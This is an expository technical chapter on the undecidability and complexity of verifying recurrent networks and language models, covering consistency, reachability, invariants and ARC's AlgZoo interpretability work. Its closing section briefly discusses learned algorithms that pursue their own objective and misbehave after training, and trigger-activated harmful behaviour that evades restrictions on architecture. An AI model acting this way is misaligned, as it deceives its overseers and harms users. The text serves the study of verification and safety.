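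Siegelmann and Sontag's construction extends the undecidability of the halting problem to recurrent networks. A computer can turn any Turing machine $M$ into the weights of a network that simulates it, with one unit that switches on if and when $M$ halts. If an algorithm could determine, for every network, whether a given unit ever switches on, we could apply it to $M$'s network to decide whether $M$ halts, so no such algorithm exists. The same argument works for any behaviour that we can make depend on that unit.

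If we run the network and the unit switches on, we know that $M$ halts. But if the unit is still off after a billion steps, it may switch on later, so we can't conclude that $M$ never halts.

### Language models that may never stop

In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018) applied this argument to language models with one layer of ReLU units, rational weights and a softmax readout. These models update only once per symbol, so each further symbol in the string lets the simulated machine take another step.

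A language model is consistent if the probabilities it gives to all finite strings add up to 1. Otherwise it has some chance of writing forever. Chen and colleagues' model can write only the letter a or an end marker. Besides the units that simulate $M$, it has three more. The first is 0 until $M$ halts and 1 afterwards. The second counts the steps. The third adds 3 at every step once the first is on. The score for another a is the second unit's value, the score for the end marker is the third minus the second, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The chance of stopping then develops as follows:

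| a's written so far | Chance of stopping if $M$ never halts | Chance of stopping if $M$ halts after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 11 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.50 |
| 15 | $1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.98 |

If $M$ never halts, the chance of stopping shrinks so fast that all finite strings have a total probability of only about 0.14. If $M$ halts, the third unit eventually overtakes the others and the model is certain to stop. The model is consistent exactly when $M$ halts, so a general test for consistency would solve the halting problem.

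Variations on this network make three more questions undecidable:

- Does any string have a probability above a given threshold? If $M$ never halts, every string in the model above has a probability below 0.12. If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the string of $3T + 5$ a's has a probability of at least 0.25. (The published proof has $3T - 5$, apparently a slip.)
- Do two networks give every string the same probability? Chen and colleagues build a network that gives a and the end marker equal chances at every step, except at the step where $M$ halts. It matches a network that always gives them equal chances only if $M$ never halts.
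- Can a smaller network do the same job? A network with no hidden units can replace the one just described exactly when $M$ never halts.

If we know that a model is consistent, the threshold question is decidable. An algorithm can list all strings and add up their probabilities until it finds one above the threshold or the remaining probability is too small for any other string to exceed it. But this may take extremely long, because no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string.

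Searching only among strings of polynomial length is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The proof uses a network that reads a string of bits as an assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula, and gives a string a probability above the threshold only if it makes the formula true. The hidden units hold whole numbers no larger than about the length of the string or the formula, so the problem is hard even without unlimited precision. Chen and colleagues see this hardness as some justification for the approximate searches that translation systems use.

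Chen and colleagues also show that training doesn't guarantee consistency. Their example is a two-layer network whose only training string is a single a. Its weights are at a local optimum, so gradient descent doesn't change them, but the network has about a 15% chance of never stopping. They chose these weights by hand, though, so the example doesn't show how often training would produce such a network.

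### Questions about every string at once

If a network makes one update per symbol, we can always find out what it does with a particular string by running it. Questions about such a network can be undecidable only if they cover infinitely many strings. Bollig proves that one of the simplest of these, whether a ReLU network accepts any string at all, is undecidable.

His proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given a list of pairs of bit strings, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, gives the same result when we join the first strings as when we join the second strings. With the pairs (1, 11) and (110, 10), taking each once in that order gives 1110 both times. The network reads a sequence of pairs and stores the two growing strings as two fractions. Each new bit $u$ changes a fraction $p$ into $(p + u)/2$, so 1110 gives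 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and finally 7/16. The network accepts if the two fractions are equal, so it accepts some sequence exactly when the problem has a solution.

The fractions need another digit for every bit, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's stack. If the hidden layer uses threshold units, the network has finitely many states, so an algorithm can decide whether it accepts at least one input.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU language model and a probabilistic automaton define the same probabilities. The problem is undecidable even for an automaton with a single state, because the network in Chen and colleagues' equivalence proof that always gives the symbol *a* and the end marker equal chances is equivalent to such an automaton.

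Another of their results is more directly relevant to safety. Suppose a finite automaton accepts exactly the strings that a model should never produce. No algorithm can decide, for every model and every such automaton, whether the model gives any of those strings at least a certain probability. An algorithm can compare a network with an automaton on a finite set of strings, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this problem is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general.

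They also show that, for models known to be consistent, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and an automaton give to any single string. Once it has checked strings that make up 99.9% of the probability under both, the two probabilities of any remaining string can't differ by more than 0.001. The guarantee covers each string separately, so many small differences could still add up.

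### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice proved a much more general result about programs, now called Rice's theorem. Every extensional property of programs is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. A property is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, not on how the program computes it. Giving the same output for 2 and 3 is an extensional property, but running in polynomial time is not.

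The proof is another reduction. Suppose a program that never gives any output lacks the property, and some program G has it. (If the silent program has the property, we can use the opposite property instead.) For any Turing machine $M$, we can write a program that runs $M$ and, if $M$ halts, does what G does. This program has the property exactly when $M$ halts, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem.

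Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for what they call RNN machines. These machines have unlimited registers and can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU. They also have instructions for counting, jumping and halting, which are already enough to simulate any Turing machine. The theorem would therefore hold without the vector operations and adds little to Rice's original result.

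Rice's theorem does not hold for ordinary recurrent networks, which make one update per symbol and then answer. For example, we can decide whether a network accepts the string 101 by running it once, even though this property depends only on the function the network computes and holds for some networks but not others. Dantsin and Wolpert define robustness as continuity, meaning that small enough changes to the input make only small changes to the output. At any given input length, every ReLU network with a fixed number of updates and a continuous readout is robust in this sense, so deciding robustness is trivial for these networks.

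### One network at a time

An undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every network, but it doesn't prevent someone from proving a property of a particular network. For example, the two-unit parity network reaches only three states, so checking both symbols in each state proves that it is correct on strings of every length. Dantsin and Wolpert compare this to software, where general verification is undecidable but people have verified particular programs.

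Such a proof may not exist for every network. If every true answer had a proof in some sound system of axioms, an algorithm could decide the question by searching through all the proofs. No algorithm can decide it, so for any such system there must be networks whose behaviour it cannot settle. These networks may be very unusual, and the theorems don't establish whether training would ever produce one.

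At fixed precision, the network is a finite automaton and all of these questions become decidable, though computing the answers may be impractical. A hidden state of 64 units with 32 bits each can take up to $2^{2048}$ values, though the network may reach only a few of them.

Consistency becomes trivial at fixed precision. With finitely many states, the probability of the end marker has a smallest value, and as long as rounding doesn't make that value 0, the model is certain to stop eventually. But if the smallest value is $10^{-30}$, the model may produce $10^{30}$ symbols before it stops. The theorem on consistency doesn't address whether the model stops within a bounded length, which is what matters to someone who needs it to stop in a reasonable time.

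### How difficulty grows with the number of steps

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied how a limit on the number of steps changes the problem. They take a ReLU network no more than four units wide and apply it again and again to four numbers between 0 and 1, with no further input. The task is to decide whether any starting point in one region leads to a state in another, such as a region of unsafe states. Its difficulty depends on how the limit is written:

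| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written in unary, so that 1,000 steps take 1,000 marks | NP-complete |
| Written in binary, so that 1,000 steps take 10 digits | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

NEXP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while the same is very widely believed but unproven for the hardest problems in NP.

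The proof again stores a Turing machine's tape as base-4 fractions with the digits 1 and 3, but verification tools usually start from a box of inputs, for example all inputs within 0.01 of a given one. Most points in a box have a 0 or a 2 among their digits and so don't represent a tape. The network uses its fourth number to detect such points. Before the machine reads a digit, the network multiplies the fraction by 4 and measures how far the result lies outside the ranges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. For 0.6, the result is 2.4, which is 0.4 too large for the first range. The fourth number then becomes positive and never returns to 0, so the network cannot reach the target region by misreading an invalid tape.

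Bournez and colleagues conclude that verification takes more computation as the number of steps grows, even in narrow networks. They also consider networks with smooth activations such as tanh, where the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases. With six units and a unary limit, the problem is still NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs are unusual in that each movement of the tape multiplies differences by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks whose updates never increase distances would avoid the two harder cases, but they have not proved it. They also say their analysis doesn't explain how verification tools perform on trained networks.

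### Proving a property up to a fixed length

To check a network on all sequences of up to $T$ symbols, a verifier can write out the $T$ steps as one feedforward network. A complete verifier, such as Marabou or α,β-CROWN, then either proves that no input in a given region produces a bad output or finds one that does. A ReLU unit is linear once we know whether it is on or off. With 64 units and 20 steps, there are 1,280 on-or-off choices and up to $2^{1280}$ combinations. The verifier needs to try both options only for units that some inputs in the region turn on and others turn off. According to Bournez and colleagues, the number of these units largely determines how much computation verification takes in practice.

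Reachability analysis instead calculates a set that contains every state the network could be in after each step. The simplest set is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each unit, but a box ignores how the units relate to each other. If two units always hold the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet a box allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors can grow with every step until the result is useless. More elaborate sets keep some of these relations. A star set, which researchers applied to recurrent networks in 2023, describes the possible states with linear formulas and constraints. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can also represent a set made of several separate pieces. Forward analysis calculates which states the network could reach from its starting states, and backward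 analysis calculates which starting states could lead to a bad one.

An invariant can remove the limit on length. Take a single unit with the update $h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h + x)$, which starts at 0 and receives inputs between 0 and 1. Unrolling it for 20 steps proves that $h$ stays below 2 for only those steps. But if $h \le 2$ before a step, then afterwards it is at most $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$, so the bound is an invariant and holds for every length. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, search for invariants automatically and use them to replace the recurrent problem with simpler, non-recurrent ones. They report that their prototype performed orders of magnitude better than earlier methods. By the theorems above, no method of this kind can succeed for every network and property, but the cases people want to check may well have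 simple invariants.

Sampling gives a weaker assurance because, like random testing during extraction, it allows rare failures. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) describes a method that draws random starting states and input sequences over a fixed number of steps and estimates the range of the outputs. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the outputs for a new random sequence have at most a chosen probability of leaving that range. Both the network and the system it models must also satisfy a stability condition.

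### Explaining very small networks

A proof that a network has a property need not explain why it does. Researchers can use *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), to test how close they can get to a full explanation. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family that ARC has studied longest, a single layer of ReLU units reads a sequence of numbers and has to find the position of the second largest.

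ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of a model's accuracy derived from its weights instead of measured on examples. To measure how much an explanation leaves to coincidence, ARC adds up, in bits, the facts about the weights that had to be checked and the accuracy that the explanation doesn't predict. For a full understanding, this total is no more than the number of bits training used to select the weights.

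| Hidden units | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

For the smallest task, ARC built a network by hand whose two units end up holding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two inputs. The sign of their difference shows which input is smaller, so this network is always right. The trained network does nearly the same, but two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this difference to derive an error rate of 1 in 13,000, which closely matched the measured rate.

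That analysis checked each region of inputs on which the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so the method is impractical for the 432-parameter network. For that network, ARC looked for units with a recognisable role. One unit holds approximately the largest input so far, excluding the most recent, and several others compare the latest input with the largest of a selection of earlier inputs. Together these make up five of the 16 units. Most of the other units have many more connections, and ARC could not use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy well.

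That accuracy is easy to measure by testing the network on 10,000 random sequences, which gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough to derive an equally good estimate from the network's weights with the same amount of computation. One use it has in mind is estimating the probability of very rare events, which sampling is likely to miss.

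This difficulty does not come from undecidability. Each AlgZoo network reads sequences of one fixed length and is linear on each of finitely many regions, so in principle we could calculate its accuracy as precisely as we like. Marzouk and de la Higuera call the trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability unavoidable, because comparing networks with automata becomes undecidable once the networks are as powerful as Turing machines. AlgZoo suggests that limiting a network's power would not be enough to make it understandable, since a network with 432 parameters and ten inputs is already too complicated for the methods ARC tried.

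### Room for unwanted algorithms

Expressive power may also affect what training produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues use "algorithmic range" for how wide a set of algorithms training could find, and "reachability" for how hard it is to find a particular one. They worry that the range may include algorithms that pursue an objective of their own, do well in training and then behave badly elsewhere. Other things being equal, a more expressive architecture leaves more room for such algorithms.

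No diagonal linear network can track arbitrary permutations of five objects at every input length in a single pass, so none can contain an algorithm that requires it.

But many unwanted behaviours need very little computing power. Suppose a network behaves normally until a particular sequence of 20 symbols appears and then does something harmful. An automaton with 21 states can detect that sequence, so restricting the network to regular languages doesn't rule out this behaviour. An architecture too weak to do this would probably also be too weak for much of the useful behaviour.

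Reachability can narrow the possibilities further, because training might fail to find an unwanted algorithm, just as it failed to find the two-layer diagonal solution for $S_3$. But to rely on this, we would need to know in advance which algorithms training cannot find. The failure on $S_3$ was discovered only by experiment, and changing the starting weights was enough to make the solution reachable.
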